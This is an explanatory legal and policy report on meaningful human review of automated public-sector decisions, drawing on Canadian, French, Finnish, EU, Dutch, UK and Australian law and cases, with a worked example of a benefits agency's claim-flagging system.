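If an official has to sign every decision, no claim gets through without a human, and the official can in principle stop any error visible in the file. But the official may not have reviewed everything the signature appears to cover. IRCC explains that a Canadian officer who makes the final decision on a routine application can overturn the software's finding of eligibility. Nalbandian reports, however, that the department told officers in the pilot not to revisit that finding unless they found something in the admissibility check or the passport that affected it. An officer therefore made the final decision on every visa, but in most of the simplest cases no officer had assessed eligibility.

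This matters little to the applicant when the automated finding is in their favour. But if the benefits agency gave the same instruction about findings of ineligibility, its officials would sign refusals without examining the reasons for them.

The period before a decision takes effect is also a good time to hear from the claimant. An official reviewing the same file as the software may miss an error that the claimant would notice at once, such as wages in the file that are not hers. Hearing the claimant is a separate safeguard from an official's signature, so a law that requires only the signature does not guarantee a hearing.

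### On appeal

France lets public authorities make some individual decisions by algorithm alone, but they may not decide appeals that way. The Conseil constitutionnel, France's constitutional court, upheld these rules in *Décision n° 2018-765 DC* (2018). The authority must state in the decision that it used an algorithm and explain the algorithm's main features on request. It may not rely solely on an algorithm that processes sensitive data, such as health records, so software alone cannot decide a disability claim on medical evidence.

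Under paragraph 70, a person who receives an automated decision must be able to ask the administration to reconsider it, and the administration may not base its answer exclusively on the algorithm. In practice, an official therefore has to look at the case. The official may still take the algorithm's result into account, and the court did not specify what else they must consider.

Finnish Customs has a stricter rule. Since January 2024, its software has been able to grant a customer's request for review, but an official must issue any decision that rejects the request or departs from it. In most cases, an official will also have made the original refusal. Under the French rule, a person refused by the software reaches an official only by appealing.

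Even people who appeal may be able to challenge only the last step. Yameena Ansari, an immigration lawyer interviewed in New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, says applicants have no formal way to challenge how the department's triage classified them. They also cannot win just by showing that software was involved. Meurrens Law's *Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Immigration* cites *Luk v. Canada*, a 2024 Federal Court ruling that using algorithms or AI to process applications is not in itself procedurally unfair.

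### When an early filter settles the outcome

Suppose the benefits agency also runs a hardship fund, with 5,000 applicants and enough money for 500 grants. Software ranks the applicants and passes the top 1,000 to officials, who spend half an hour on each and choose 500. The officials have a real choice and may well make it carefully, but the software alone has already rejected the other 4,000 applicants, and the officials' review comes too late to help them.

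*Is That Your Final Decision?* (Binns and Veale, 2021) examines how Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts solely automated decisions, applies to processes of this kind, where software and people act at different stages. The paper calls these processes multi-stage profiling and identifies five complications. The hardship fund illustrates most of them.

One problem is that human input can be adequate in general and still miss a whole group. The agency can point to 500 hours of careful work by its officials, but none of that time went to the 4,000. The law also does not make clear when the decision is made. The agency will say it decides when it awards the grants, while a rejected applicant will say the ranking was the decision. The early step can also rule out an outcome before any official sees the case. Finally, a focus on the final step draws attention away from the earlier ones. Mireille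 Hildebrandt, who reviewed the article for the online law journal Jotwell, considers this last problem perhaps the most significant, because the earlier automated decisions shape the final decision-maker's choices.

The remaining difficulty is how to measure the effect on people. The agency's main system assesses all 100,000 claimants and could lead to a refusal for any of them, but it flags only 12,000. If possible effects count under the law, the system's assessment of every claimant is significant. If only actual effects count, most claimants have no grounds for complaint, even though the same software judged them in the same way.

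Software can determine a result by combining people's judgments as well as by filtering. In a talk at a Cambridge law centre, CIPIL (2020), Binns described three typical roles for automated systems: supporting a decision, triaging cases and consolidating human decisions. In the third role, three officials might each rate an applicant's hardship, and the software might combine their ratings into a rank that no person chose.

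Binns and Veale doubted that courts and regulators could find interpretations that are clear, fair and consistent across realistic cases. A Dutch court had already faced part of the problem in a case about SyRI, a government system that linked personal data to find possible welfare fraud. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025) explains that the court held that submitting a risk report about someone affected them significantly, although the report had no legal effect. The court considered this effect when deciding whether the legislation violated the right to private life, but did not rule on whether the report was an automated decision under Article 22. The EU Court of Justice later ruled on decisive credit scores, which partly answered the question of which step in a process counts as the decision.

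Canadian visa triage is a milder case than the hardship fund because every application reaches an officer. The dispute is about whether triage affects the officer's decision. The department says it does not. Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed, another lawyer interviewed by New Canadian Media, argues that officers tend to look for reasons to refuse a file flagged as high-risk. The public evidence does not settle the matter. A ministerial briefing, IRCC (2025), reports a 16 per cent higher global refusal rate in 2024 after tighter screening that included changes to risk triaging. But the department also gave officers new guidance and drew on new intelligence, and the briefing does not separate the effects.

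### What each position costs

Where in the process the benefits agency puts its officials greatly affects its staffing. The table assumes 10 minutes for an ordinary review, as before, one minute to check a data match, and an hour for an appeal, because the official has to start afresh. One in twenty of the 12,000 refused claimants appeals.

| Where officials act | Claims they examine | Time per claim | Hours a year |
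|---|---|---|---|
| Before sorting, to check the data match | 100,000 | 1 minute | 1,700 |
| Only on claims flagged for refusal | 12,000 | 10 minutes | 2,000 |
| On flagged claims and a 10 per cent sample of approvals | 20,800 | 10 minutes | 3,500 |
| Only on claims the software cannot settle | 5,000 | 10 minutes | 800 |
| On every claim before the decision takes effect | 100,000 | 10 minutes | 16,700 |
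| Only on appeal | 600 | 1 hour | 600 |

Reviewing every claim instead of only the flagged ones adds about 14,700 hours, all spent on approvals. If 1 per cent of the approvals are wrong and officials catch every mistake, they will find one for every 17 hours of work, compared with one every 100 minutes if 10 per cent of the flagged refusals are wrong. So the agency would probably do better to review all the refusals and only a sample of the approvals.

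The sample costs as much per error found, but it can also reveal errors the officials never see. If 60 of the 88 mistaken approvals in the sample come from the same faulty wage file, the agency can correct the file and search the other 79,200 approvals for the same fault.

An agency that must review every claim but cannot hire more staff will have to shorten each review. The present 2,000 hours, spread over 100,000 claims, would leave 72 seconds for each. Reviews this short may be close to existing practice. Ziaie Moayyed cites internal figures suggesting that Canadian officers spend under two minutes on each temporary resident application.

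## What counts as real human involvement, and what is only a signature?

An official who has 72 seconds for each claim and signs every refusal has, on paper, decided every case, but data protection law may still treat those decisions as solely automated if the official contributed too little. Administrative law adds duties that apply even when a person clearly made the decision, so the decision can still be unlawful.

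### When the score is already the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, estimates how likely people are to repay a loan by comparing them with others who have similar characteristics. A lender turned down a woman known in the court papers as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

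In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA judgment, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) held that calculating a credit score was itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, even though banks decided whether to lend. The GDPR does not define "decision", and the court read the word broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. Software alone had produced the score. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low, so the CJEU concluded that the score played "a determining role".

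The court also wanted to close a gap. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not have found out how her score was produced. SCHUFA would have owed her no explanation, and the bank could not have given one because it did not know. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) describes a later ruling, from 2025, in which the court required organisations to explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. An organisation that claims a trade secret must put that claim before a regulator or court and cannot simply refuse to answer.

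In the SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU treated Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not the affected person invokes it. This helps people who do not know their rights. Nearly two in five Dutch residents did not know they could ask for human intervention, according to a survey by the Dutch data protection authority reported in PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). The court also held that a national law authorising automated decisions must at least let people obtain human intervention, give their view and challenge the result. A legislature therefore cannot authorise a benefits agency to automate refusals without these protections.

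The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to rewrite Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. The proposal also states that an organisation may automate a decision even if a human could have made it. The change would probably matter less to public bodies than to companies, since public bodies mostly need an authorising law anyway.

The court did not specify how strongly someone must rely on a score before the score becomes the decision. Suppose the benefits agency's officials refuse 11,880 of the 12,000 claims its system flags, or 99 per cent. That looks like "almost all cases", so the flag may itself be the decision even though an official signs each refusal. If they refused 7,200, or 60 per cent, the flag would look more like a reason to examine the claim.

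Officials may agree with the flag 99 per cent of the time because they copy it, or because they check the papers and find that it is nearly always right. The court did not have to distinguish between these explanations, because it relied on the German court's finding about outcomes and did not examine how bank staff reached their refusals.

An agency could also argue that SCHUFA concerned two separate organisations, and that the gap in explanations disappears when one body both calculates the score and makes the decision. This argument is probably weak, because the court based its broad reading of "decision" on the wording of the GDPR and used the gap only as a further reason.

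### What regulators expect of the reviewer

Regulators have concentrated on the conditions in which the person works. EU data protection authorities wrote in 2017 that human involvement must be more than "a token review", as Rijo notes. They also said that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), turns this into practical questions about the person, the technology, the work process and the organisation's management. The authority says the draft is not a checklist, because not every question fits every process.

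Most accounts put authority first. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (EDPS, 2025) defines the human operator as someone with proper training and enough authority to override the system. It also notes that a common flawed assumption about oversight is that operators have this authority. Under the Dutch draft, reviewers should also use their authority when a case calls for it, according to PPC Land. An official who can agree with the system in one click but needs a manager's permission to disagree has only limited authority.

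The reviewer also needs information, including facts the system did not use. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens gives the example of a misplaced comma that makes an amount look fraudulently high. An algorithm might flag the amount, but a person would quickly see the typing error. Similarly, software might flag an empty address field when the person has a protected address. The authority warns that a decision could still count as solely automated if reviewers have no room to judge whether such facts matter.

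More information is not always better, however. The Dutch authority points out that data protection law limits what an organisation may collect, especially about matters such as health, and that further questions can burden the person being asked. It also accepts that reviewers have biases, which may sometimes be a reason to withhold a factor from them.

**Competence** means knowing both the subject and the system. The authority considers meaningful review easier to organise for rule-based software than for machine-learned systems. Even an expert may struggle to defend a judgement against an algorithm's score. In one of the authority's examples, an interviewer concludes from experience that a job applicant lacks leadership qualities, but an algorithm has scored the applicant 9 based on the cover letter. The interviewer may start to doubt a sound judgement because it is harder to explain than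 the score.

Reviewers also need enough time, and the EDPS tells organisations to provide it. There is no general legal minimum. Ten minutes may be ample for a claim with one payslip but far too little for one from a self-employed person with three years of accounts.

**Independence** depends partly on what the reviewer's employer wants. In another Dutch example, an intermediary handles claims for insurers and tells both its software designers and its reviewers not to decide in policyholders' favour too often. The reviewers may be well informed and have plenty of time, but these instructions still bias the result. A benefits office that gave its officials monthly savings targets would create the same problem.

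A reviewer is also more independent if they contribute something the software does not. The draft describes a delivery company where an algorithm processes the customer's rating of a delivery person, while a human judges whether the written complaint is specific and serious. The company decides only after both steps are complete. By contrast, an official who only checks the algorithm's arithmetic will probably reach the same answer as the algorithm.

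The last factor is **actual influence** on the result. The UK Information Commissioner's guidance on AI and data protection, written before the 2025 reform, says reviewers must weigh up and interpret the system's recommendation and consider all the available data and additional factors. If they routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output, the decision may count as solely automated. The reformed UK law also requires anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful to consider how far the decision was reached through profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. This moves the UK test closer to SCHUFA because it draws attention to how much of the result came from the score.

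The EDPS sets a more demanding standard in its paper, which it says is not a legal interpretation. It considers human oversight meaningful if active involvement improves the quality of the system's decisions. An official with full authority, the whole file and an hour to read it might still make worse decisions than the software. This official's involvement would probably be meaningful under the GDPR, because it changes outcomes, but would not meet the EDPS's definition. An agency that satisfies the law therefore cannot assume that its officials improve decisions.

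### Symbolic review and no review at Uber

Two Dutch cases about Uber drivers show how these factors work in a dispute. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on drivers whose accounts Uber had permanently deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber said that members of its risk team in Kraków had investigated each case by hand after receiving a fraud signal. The lower court had accepted these reviews, but the appeal court found that Uber had not shown them to be "much more than a purely symbolic act", in the translation given by the barristers' chambers Fountain Court.

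According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the judgment, Uber had no personal contact with the drivers and did not hear their side. The court also had no examples or figures showing that the risk team had ever spoken to a driver after an initial block and used the conversation to decide what to do. Uber had to show that its reviewers affected the decisions, and naming a team that handled the files was not enough. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*, an EU agency's record of the case, adds that Uber could not rely on trade secrets to withhold information relevant to explaining the decisions.

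The second case began with complaints from 171 French drivers. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority imposed a much larger fine, €824,990,000, on Uber for making fully automated decisions about drivers and not telling them enough about it. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's systems temporarily deactivated accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated accounts whose ratings stayed low. Drivers could not earn through Uber while their accounts were deactivated. The incidents took place between 2018 and 2022, and the authority says the violations have stopped.

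Uber disputes an important part of this. In *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, a Reuters report based on the decision, Sterling quotes the company as saying that its policies include human review. Uber also says that it never automated permanent deactivations, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that low ratings led to the deactivation of only 126 drivers in Europe in 2021. The company has appealed, so the courts may still change the findings or the fine.

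The fine gives little guidance on how much review is enough, because the authority found no review to assess. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator that cooperated on the case, refers to "the complete absence of human intervention". The 2023 judgment is a better guide for an agency that already has officials in place and wants to know whether their involvement counts.

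The fine is still relevant to benefits agencies because it covers temporary measures. An agency that automatically stops payments while it investigates a fraud flag treats a claimant much as Uber treated a driver. Monique Verdier, the Dutch authority's deputy chair, said a human should have looked at the decisions first. If no law authorises the automatic stop, an official's review a week later comes too late, because the claimant has already gone without money.

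### Deciding lawfully with a system's advice

An official whose involvement is meaningful under the GDPR must still meet the ordinary duties of administrative law. In English law, one of these is the duty to make adequate inquiries, known as the Tameside duty after a 1976 case. A newly elected council in Greater Manchester had dropped a plan to turn its grammar schools into comprehensives, and the education secretary ordered it to go ahead, saying it was acting unreasonably. The House of Lords held the order unlawful. Lord Diplock said the court had to decide whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it correctly.

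Both parts of this duty apply to advice from software. Suppose the benefits agency trained its model on past claims and on whether officials refused them. A score of 0.83 means that the claim resembles those that officials used to refuse. The legal question is whether this claimant meets the conditions for the benefit. An official who treats the score as the answer has asked the wrong question, however carefully they read it. Williams's *Rethinking Administrative Law for Algorithmic Decision Making* lists the use of correlation in place of causation among the problems these systems raise for administrative law, along with their opacity and the ease with which one error spreads to many cases.

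The second part concerns what the official finds out before deciding. Browne Jacobson's *AI in local decision making* warns that an authority may struggle to defend a decision if it cannot explain where the key inputs came from, whether they were relevant and how good they were. If a claimant's record shows somebody else's wages, a reasonable inquiry might be to check her name and date of birth against the employer's entry. The case for checking would be stronger if she had written to say she never worked there.

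The agency can measure the model's error rates once, find the kinds of claim the model handles badly and tell the officials, so that they do not have to test the whole model each time they open a file. If it has done none of this, its officials have little basis for deciding how much weight a score deserves, and the agency will find it harder to show that they were properly informed.

The Tameside duty has limits. In a 2014 dispute about where to rebury Richard III, the High Court explained that the public body mainly decides how far to inquire. A court steps in only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information. An official who relied on a score that had performed well in testing might meet that standard, but one who ignored the claimant's letter would struggle to. Even a successful claimant usually wins only a fresh decision, and the court must normally refuse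 a remedy if the outcome would very probably have been much the same without the error.

Offering an official too few choices on screen can also unlawfully fetter their discretion. The law firm Pinsent Masons gives the example of a decision-maker who could choose among several outcomes but adopts a simple yes-or-no process based on an algorithm's recommendation. If the benefits agency may accept late claims for good reason, the official might want to ask for evidence, accept the claim from a later date or wait for a hospital letter. A screen with only "confirm refusal" and "pay in full" rules out all three, however long the official spends on the file.

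### A human check on facial recognition

Some duties fall on the organisation, and no reviewer can perform them case by case. The leading example is *Bridges*, decided by the Court of Appeal of England and Wales in 2020. South Wales Police used cameras to scan faces in public places and compare them with a watchlist. When the software reported a possible match, an officer looked at the two images, and the police acted only if the officer agreed. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged two deployments.

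One of the claimant's arguments relied on the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. The lower court had given weight to the fact that an officer checked the system's matches. The Court of Appeal accepted that this check was an important safeguard for privacy and data protection, but held that it did not satisfy the equality duty. The duty concerns the process an authority follows when it adopts and uses a system, so a later check on individual matches cannot replace it. The court also reasoned that people make mistakes too, as courts have long recognised when witnesses identify strangers.

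The force had never satisfied itself, directly or through independent testing, that the software was free of unacceptable bias by race or sex. The manufacturer would not disclose the make-up of its training data for commercial reasons. The court found that the police had not done enough to check for bias, though it did not find that the software was biased. It said that other forces planning to use the technology would want to do everything reasonable to check.

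Officers checking the alerts could not have determined whether the software was more likely to wrongly flag women than men. A police review of 290 alerts found that 66 per cent of those for men were false, compared with 82 per cent of those for women. These figures suggest a possible problem, but working out how often the software wrongly flagged each group would also require knowing how many men and women walked past the cameras. The system deleted the data of people who did not match, and an officer comparing two photographs would not have seen any of this information.

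A benefits agency is in a similar position if its system flags disabled claimants too often. Even if its officials correctly overturn some of the flags, the agency would still have to test the system across all 100,000 claims. Under *Bridges*, the equality duty also resembles the duty in Tameside, and *Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps* discusses both as possible grounds for challenging public bodies that decide without collecting the information they need.

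### Two officials and the same claim

Suppose the system gives a score of 0.83 to a claimant whose record contains another person's wages, and recommends refusal. The agency could show the official only the score, or it could provide the file and the power to disagree.

| Factor | The official sees only the score | The official sees the file |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Must confirm, or ask a manager for permission to depart | Can reject the recommendation and choose another outcome |
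| Information | A name and "0.83" | The form, the wage records and their origin, any letters, and the score |
| Competence | Knows how to use the screen | Knows the benefit rules and where the system tends to fail |
| Time | 72 seconds | 10 minutes, or longer if the claim needs it |
| Independence | Departures count against the official's performance | Departures carry no penalty |
| Actual influence | Refuses nearly every flagged claim and can give no reason beyond the score | Gives reasons from the file and sometimes pays flagged claims |

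The official who sees only the score cannot discover that the wage figure is wrong, so the signature only gives a misleading impression that someone checked. This refusal is almost certainly a solely automated decision under the GDPR, and it probably fails the Tameside duty because nobody inquired into the claimant's case. It does not necessarily breach the GDPR, because national law may authorise automated refusals.

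The official who sees the file has a good chance of noticing that the wages came from an employer the claimant never mentioned, so this official's involvement is probably meaningful. A quick check of the employer's entry should satisfy *Tameside*. But under *Bridges*, an agency that had never tested the system for bias could still be in breach of its equality duty, even if every official did the job perfectly.

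The result is less clear when the second official refuses 99 per cent of flagged claims after reading each file. The official passes on the regulators' factors because they had the authority, information and time to disagree, and can explain each refusal. On a strict reading of SCHUFA, the flag could still play a determining role because it leads to refusal in almost all cases. The better view is probably that a flag plays a determining role only if the official would have decided differently without it, but the CJEU did not say so. The agency's best evidence would be the reasons its officials recorded and the 120 flagged claims they paid.

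The factors can also conflict. Canada's immigration department, for instance, hides its triage system's analysis from visa officers, which gives them more independence but less information. Regulators want reviewers to have both, but an agency may have to choose. Hiding the analysis makes more sense if the official reads the whole file and decides afresh, because the official can then reach the right answer without knowing the system's. It makes much less sense if the analysis has already determined which claims the official receives.

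## What must people approve again when the system learns or is changed?

Somebody has to approve the benefits agency's system before the agency starts using it. The approval is based on evidence about one version of the software, such as its error rate in tests and a lawyer's view that its rules match the statute. After a change, that evidence may be out of date, even though the officials' screens look the same.

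Comparing overall error rates may not reveal the problem. Suppose the first version wrongly flags 1,200 of the agency's 100,000 claims a year, and 100 of these come from self-employed people. The next version wrongly flags the same number, but 700 come from self-employed people. The overall error rate hasn't changed, but officials who have learned to trust the system on claims from self-employed people now have good reason not to.

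### How a system can change

Some models keep learning while they are in use. The agency's model might adjust itself every night to the officials' latest decisions, so no one chooses a new version or has a fixed version to test. It would also learn from a distorted sample, because officials review only the claims it flags. If they wrongly refuse claims from people with irregular wages, the model learns to flag more of these claims, and the officials then refuse more of them.

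When staff retrain the model, they fit it to newer data at a time they choose and then replace the old version, so someone can test the new version before it affects any claims.

Managers can also change the results without changing the model, by moving the score at which the system flags a claim or by adding a source of data. An existing source can change too. If an employer's file switches from weekly to monthly pay and the software still reads the figures as weekly, every claimant in the file seems to earn more than four times their real wage.

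A supplier may change a part of the system that the agency does not control. Suppose the agency uses a language model to summarise claimants' letters for its officials, and the supplier replaces it with one that writes shorter summaries. The new summaries leave out the hospital stay that explains a missed interview. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's 2023 directive partly addresses this for proprietary software. It requires a department to receive and keep every released version, and the government to retain the right to test it. These requirements are hard to apply to a language model that runs only on the supplier's servers, so an agency would probably need a contract that fixes the version or guarantees notice of updates.

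If the claimants change but the software doesn't, only monitoring can prompt someone to reconsider the approval. For example, if a large factory closes, thousands of people with long work histories may claim for the first time, and the model will have been trained on few people like them.

The law can change too. A rule that the software applied correctly one day may be unlawful the next, and the software will keep applying it until someone notices.

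### A lower threshold and shorter reviews

Moving a threshold can leave reviewers less time for each case, though it may look like the smallest of these changes because a manager can do it in minutes. If it raises the benefits agency's flags from 12,000 to 20,000 a year, as in the earlier example, the same 2,000 staff hours allow only 6 minutes for each review instead of 10. Keeping reviews at 10 minutes would take about 3,330 hours, or two-thirds more staff time. The rules for reviewers would not have changed, and they would still have the whole file and full authority to disagree with the system.

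The flags also become less reliable. Earlier examples assumed that 10 per cent of flags and 1 per cent of approvals were wrong. On those figures, only 880 of the 88,000 claims the system used to approve were ineligible, so at least 7,120 of the 8,000 extra flags are for people who qualify. Mistaken flags rise from 1,200 to at least 8,320. If officials still miss one mistaken flag in ten despite the shorter reviews, wrongful refusals rise from 120 to at least 832, while the agency prevents at most 880 more wrongful payments.

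That might still be reasonable if wrongful payments were very costly. But whoever approves the new threshold needs to see the staffing figures as well as the model's test results, because testing the model alone would show no change.

### The French rule on algorithms that revise themselves

The senators who challenged France's 2018 law on decisions made solely by algorithm were particularly worried about learning systems. They argued that if software can rewrite its own rules, officials cannot know which rules produced a decision, and the state cannot publish rules that nobody can determine in advance. The Conseil constitutionnel rejected the challenge in *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (2018) but read two limits into the law.

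Under paragraph 69, the controller (the body responsible for the data processing) must define the rules and criteria in advance. The algorithm may apply only the law in force, so a benefits agency cannot use it to add a new condition for payment.

Under paragraph 71, the controller must also keep control of the algorithm and how it changes. It must be able to explain to each person, in detail and in an intelligible form, how it applied the algorithm to them. The court concluded that a public body cannot use an algorithm as the sole basis of an individual decision if the algorithm can revise its own rules without the controller's control and validation. *France* (Lanna, 2026), a survey of French law on automated decisions, still lists full control of the processing among the conditions for full automation.

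Under the rule, an agency could still let a copy of the model learn, freeze the result, test it, and put it into use once a responsible person has validated it. In effect, this turns continuous learning into retraining. The court did not specify whether people must validate every revision or may validate the learning process once and then let it run. The stricter reading fits the court's reasoning better, because an agency that had approved only the process could not tell a claimant which rule it had applied when it refused her claim.

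The rule covers only decisions that rest solely on an algorithm. At the benefits agency, it would apply to the 88,000 automatic approvals but not to the 12,000 flagged claims, provided that officials really decide those claims. The agency would still have to validate each new version of the model, because the model that flags claims also approves the rest by not flagging them.

If a supplier updates a system and will not explain what it changed, the agency may be unable to give claimants the detailed explanation that the court requires. French authorities have some protection against this because, as Lanna notes, they design most of their systems themselves, including those for family allowances and income tax. They more often buy software from companies for security and policing.

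### Finland's published deployment decisions

Finnish agencies must write their processing rules in advance and adopt a formal decision before they automate a procedure. *Automated decision-making* (KEHA Centre, 2024) is one such decision, by a state agency that supports the employment services. The decision automates certain statements about jobseekers, which the bodies that pay unemployment benefit use in their own decisions. A head of unit presented it, a director approved it, and the agency published it online with both names.

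The processing rules determine how the software reaches a result, which cases it handles and when it must pass one to an official. For example, if a jobseeker volunteers a statement during the hearing stage, an official has to deal with it. A threshold like the benefits agency's would therefore be part of the written rules, and anyone who changed it would have to update the documents. The KEHA Centre uses no learning models, so its rules change only when people change them.

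For at least five years after a case closes, the agency must also be able to show which rules the software applied and at which stages an official took part. If someone finds a faulty rule, the agency can then trace the cases it affected. The agency has named people responsible for handling such errors.

The main weakness is that the KEHA Centre did not specify which later changes would need a new deployment decision. It uses a continuous risk analysis to set the criteria for sending cases to officials, so those criteria may change while the published decision stays the same. The decision lists the processing rules among the documents it is based on, which suggests the agency should at least reconsider its approval after a major change to those rules. Nobody can appeal against the deployment decision itself, so a jobseeker who thinks the agency should never have approved a rule has to contest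 the rule's effect on her own case.

### Canada's duty to update the impact assessment

Section 6.1.3 of Canada's 2023 directive requires the assistant deputy minister responsible for the programme to review and update a system's impact assessment on a schedule and when the system's functionality or scope changes. Before a system goes into operation, the department also needs approval from its deputy head (its most senior official) at impact level III, or from the Treasury Board at level IV. Systems at levels I and II need no such approval.

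The Government of Canada's guide treats a significantly modified system as a new one that the department must check against the directive. The department completes a new impact assessment to see whether further requirements apply. If the score moves the benefits system from level II to level III, the deputy head must approve it and officials must start making the final decisions. If the level stays the same, it is less clear whether the deputy head has to approve the system again.

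The guide gives examples of significant changes for systems that predate April 2020, and they are a sensible starting point for newer systems too. A department makes a significant change if it upgrades the system's analytical capabilities, applies it to a different group of clients or uses it for another service. Security patches and routine maintenance do not count, and neither does retraining that has no significant effect on how the system works.

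The exception for retraining is reasonable, but a department cannot know whether it applies until it has tested the new version. The two versions that each wrongly flagged 1,200 people would look equivalent unless someone compared their results for the self-employed. The threshold change is also debatable, because the agency could argue that the model works as before, while a claimant could reply that the system now sends 8,000 more people for possible refusal.

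Under the guide, a pilot counts as being in production if its results contribute to decisions about real clients, so a department must assess a new version before trying it on claimants.

The Government of Canada's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* proposed requiring the assistant deputy minister to approve each updated assessment as well as complete it. The June 2025 amendment, which strengthened senior officials' accountability, may have adopted this wording.

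### Changes planned in advance under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act allows high-risk systems to keep learning in use. The provider must first complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. For benefit systems, the provider does this itself, without an outside body. At that stage, it can set out in the technical documentation how the system and its performance may change later. Changes within this plan do not need a new assessment.

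A system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". This means a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. For example, a provider might plan to retrain the system monthly on the same kinds of data and set a maximum error rate for each group of claimants. A version within those limits could go into use without a new assessment, but adding health records would probably require one.

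Planning changes in advance makes frequent updates practical and forces the provider to think about limits before there is pressure to release a new version. However, a vague plan could cover almost any change. The Act also requires providers of learning systems to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased results shape the data the system later learns from, as with the claimants who have irregular wages.

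If the benefits agency makes a substantial modification itself, it takes on the provider's duties. Retraining a purchased model on its own claims in a way the supplier had not planned might count as such a modification. An agency that used a general-purpose language model to assess eligibility could also become a provider, because it would have given the model a high-risk purpose. A deployer that has to assess the effect on fundamental rights must also update that assessment when it goes out of date, which could well happen after a large rise in the number of flags per official.

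An agency in France that wanted a learning system to decide claims alone would have to satisfy both the AI Act and French law once the Act's high-risk duties apply in December 2027. A plan the provider approved in advance under the Act would probably not be enough, since French law requires control and validation by the public body that makes the decisions.

| Rule | Who approves a change | What triggers approval | Claims in progress | Past decisions |
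|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, for decisions by algorithm alone | The public body responsible for the processing | The algorithm revises its own rules | No general hold, but an unvalidated version cannot decide alone | The public body reconsiders them if the person appeals |
| Finland, KEHA Centre | A named director approves the procedure | Introduction of the procedure; no stated test for later changes | Officials take cases that need individual judgement | Jobseekers can ask for reconsideration |
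| Canada, 2023 directive | The assistant deputy minister updates the assessment; levels III and IV need higher approval to operate | A change in functionality or scope, or a scheduled review | No specific rule | Clients use the ordinary means of challenge |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | The provider | An unplanned change that affects compliance or purpose | The agency must suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk the Act covers | No automatic reopening |

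### Approving a system and deciding a claim

An official's signature on every refusal does not amount to approval of a new version of the system. Whoever approves the version has to judge how it will treat claimants in general, which requires test results for different groups and a lawyer's comparison of the rules with the current statute. An official deciding a claim needs that claimant's file. The file may show something the approver could not have known, such as a stay in hospital, but it cannot show that mistaken flags on self-employed people have risen from 100 to 700.

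A change also affects claims already in the queue. The benefits agency flags about 230 claims a week. If it finds a fault in a new version and needs two weeks to correct it, it could hold the 460 or so claims flagged in that time. Holding the automatic approvals as well would delay payments to nearly 3,400 people. Unless the fault concerns approvals, the agency would do better to hold only the flagged claims.

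An improved model would probably score some of last year's claims differently, but this does not make the old refusals unlawful if officials decided them properly on the facts. If the old version applied the wrong income limit, however, the agency should look for the affected claimants itself, because many of them will not appeal. It needs a record of which version handled each claim; otherwise, it may have to search every refusal from that year.

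### When Australia's law changed and the software did not

Australia cancelled job seekers' payments using a system that its agencies had not updated after Parliament changed the law. The cancellations involved no new model or threshold.

Under the Targeted Compliance Framework, people on income support must do things such as attend appointments and apply for jobs. Those who repeatedly fail can enter a "penalty zone", where a third failure leads to cancellation of their payment. They then lose four weeks' money and have to apply again. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), an official at Services Australia, which pays the benefits, considered whether the person had a reasonable excuse. If not, the official recorded the failure, and the system immediately cancelled the payment.

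This was lawful at first, because under the statute the decision-maker "must" impose the penalty. On 8 April 2022 an amendment replaced "must" with "may". Officials now also had to decide whether cancellation was the right response for a person who had no reasonable excuse. Someone might have missed a morning appointment but turned up that afternoon, for example. Neither agency added a step for this decision. Officials did not make it, and the system kept cancelling payments as soon as they recorded a failure.

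An official considered every case before the cancellation, so a human was in the loop throughout. The decisions could have met a rule that required only human involvement and still been unlawful.

The mistake began when the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) prepared the amendment. Its policy staff assumed its lawyers knew about the automation, and the lawyers assumed the policy staff understood what the new wording meant. Services Australia asked about the removal of "must" and described a meeting on the changes as critically important. DEWR replied that the bill would support existing processes, not change them, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman found no record of further concerns.

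Quality checks did not catch the error either. DEWR tested whether the software followed its business rules, but could not show that it had tested those rules against the statute. Services Australia looked for decisions without a legal basis, but assumed that the automatic cancellations had one. The ombudsman's guidance tells agencies to test a system each time they modify it, starting from the legislation. To catch this error, the agencies would also have had to test when the legislation changed but the system did not.

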